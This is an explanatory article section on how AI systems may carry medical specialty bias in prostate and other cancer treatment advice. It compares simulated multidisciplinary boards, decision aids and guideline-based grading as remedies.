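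In Stifini and colleagues' study of digestive cancers, GPT-5 departed from the real board's decision for 16 of the 100 patients when playing a surgical oncologist and for 16 when playing a medical oncologist. Eleven patients were in both groups. If the departures were independent, we would expect about three. Real doctors' departures would overlap too, since some cases are harder than others, but an overlap of 11 out of 16 suggests that the second role added little.

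They also asked GPT-5 to write all three specialists' views in one answer and then combine them. This made the roles look more distinct, as the share of the surgeon's answers that strayed into another specialty's treatment fell from 61% to 20%. But the combined advice matched the real board for 82 patients, compared with 83 when GPT-5 answered as a board and 87 for a majority vote among three separately prompted roles. These differences could be due to chance.

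Voting can't remove a preference that all the roles share, and may strengthen it. Suppose three roles each recommend surgery to 60% of the men for whom either treatment would do. If they decide independently, the majority will recommend surgery to 65%. If they always agree, it will recommend surgery to 60%, and the men will wrongly believe that three specialists reached the same view. Using models from different developers might make the opinions more independent, but those models learn from much of the same medical literature.

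### Decision aids

A decision aid is a booklet, video or website that describes the reasonable options and their likely results, often with questions to help patients work out what matters to them. Urologists and radiation oncologists can both check its wording before patients see it, which they can't do with a private consultation. In trials, decision aids generally leave patients better informed, but they have a smaller and less consistent effect on which treatment people choose.

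One likely reason is that patients still see a specialist afterwards. All 108 men in the study by Delaney and colleagues had received a booklet, and their two doctors still often gave them different advice. Because every man had the booklet, the study can't show whether they would have been more easily swayed without it. Urology Times' *Active surveillance uptake driven by urologists’ recommendations* reports that a urologist's recommendation influenced whether men with newly diagnosed low-risk cancer chose surveillance. In the systematic review *Key Determinants Influencing Treatment Decision-Making for and Adherence to Active Surveillance*, a quarter of the studies found the doctor's recommendation to be a principal factor.

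Neutral decision aids are also hard to write. The same review describes a study in which avoiding words such as "cancer" raised the probability of preferring surveillance from 75% to 82% among patients and from 65% to 82% among their partners. A decision aid has to use some name for the disease, and urologists and radiation oncologists could approve either wording.

A chatbot could be an interactive decision aid that explains a text both specialties had approved and asks the man about his priorities. But balanced information would not guarantee neutral advice. In tests by Chandak and colleagues, models usually mentioned the values on both sides of a dilemma, yet recommended the same option almost every time. A developer would probably have to stop the chatbot from recommending a treatment until the man had said what mattered to him.

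### Grading against guidelines

If raters share their specialty's preferences, a developer could grade a model's answers against written guidelines instead. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) described a way to do this on a large scale, using 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work doctors consult on diagnosis and treatment.

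A language model turns each article's treatment section into a decision tree, with branches for factors such as the disease's severity, the patient's other illnesses and the response to earlier treatment. For each path through the tree, it writes an invented patient and a list of what a good answer should contain. After automatic checks against the article, this produced 3,200 cases for the main test. Another model grades each answer from 1 (a major departure from the guidance) to 4 (acceptable). The researchers, most of whom work at Google, adjusted the grader to match doctors' ratings.

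With this method, the developer doesn't have to decide how much weight to give urologists and radiation oncologists. Using a separate reward model for each specialty would still leave that decision to the developer. The method should also catch some kinds of specialty bias. For example, a model would lose points for recommending PCI where the guidance called for bypass surgery, and the New York cardiologists would have lost points for the same reason.

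But Bergamaschi and colleagues note that specialty societies write many guidelines, and that BMJ Best Practice offers expert opinion where the evidence is scarce or equivocal. Specialty bias is hardest to rule out in those cases. Mammography guidelines, for instance, may have depended partly on whether the panel included a radiologist. Guidance also differs between countries. The researchers wrote 731 further cases in which the American and international editions disagree, so whether an answer is correct can depend on the edition.

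Grading a model's answers against a guideline can miss a preference for one treatment, even if the guideline is perfectly neutral. If the guideline accepts both surgery and radiation, a model could recommend surgery to every man and have every answer graded correct. To find the preference, the developer would also have to count how often the model recommends each treatment across many men.

The model could also pass any bias in the guidelines on to doctors. In a study where nine primary care doctors each worked on some of 200 cases, seeing an AI's recommendations raised the share of their plans that followed the guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0%, largely because they left out fewer steps. This is a benefit where the guidelines are sound, but if they favour one specialty, a model that follows them closely would spread that preference to doctors who had not shared it.

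| Remedy | Evidence in people | Evidence in models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and labels | In an experiment, admitting bias raised the choice of surgery from 64% to 74% | Labels are still a proposal | Can increase trust in biased advice |
| Several specialties together | More surveillance at joint clinics, but without random assignment | The best simulated board scored 2.78 out of 5 for matching real ones | Roles played by one model share its preferences |
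| Decision aids | Patients are better informed, with less consistent effects on their choices | Models can explain both sides and still favour one | The specialist's advice may outweigh the aid |
| Grading against guidelines | Doctors followed guidance more often with AI help | Measures adherence, not specialty bias | Misses a preference between two accepted treatments |
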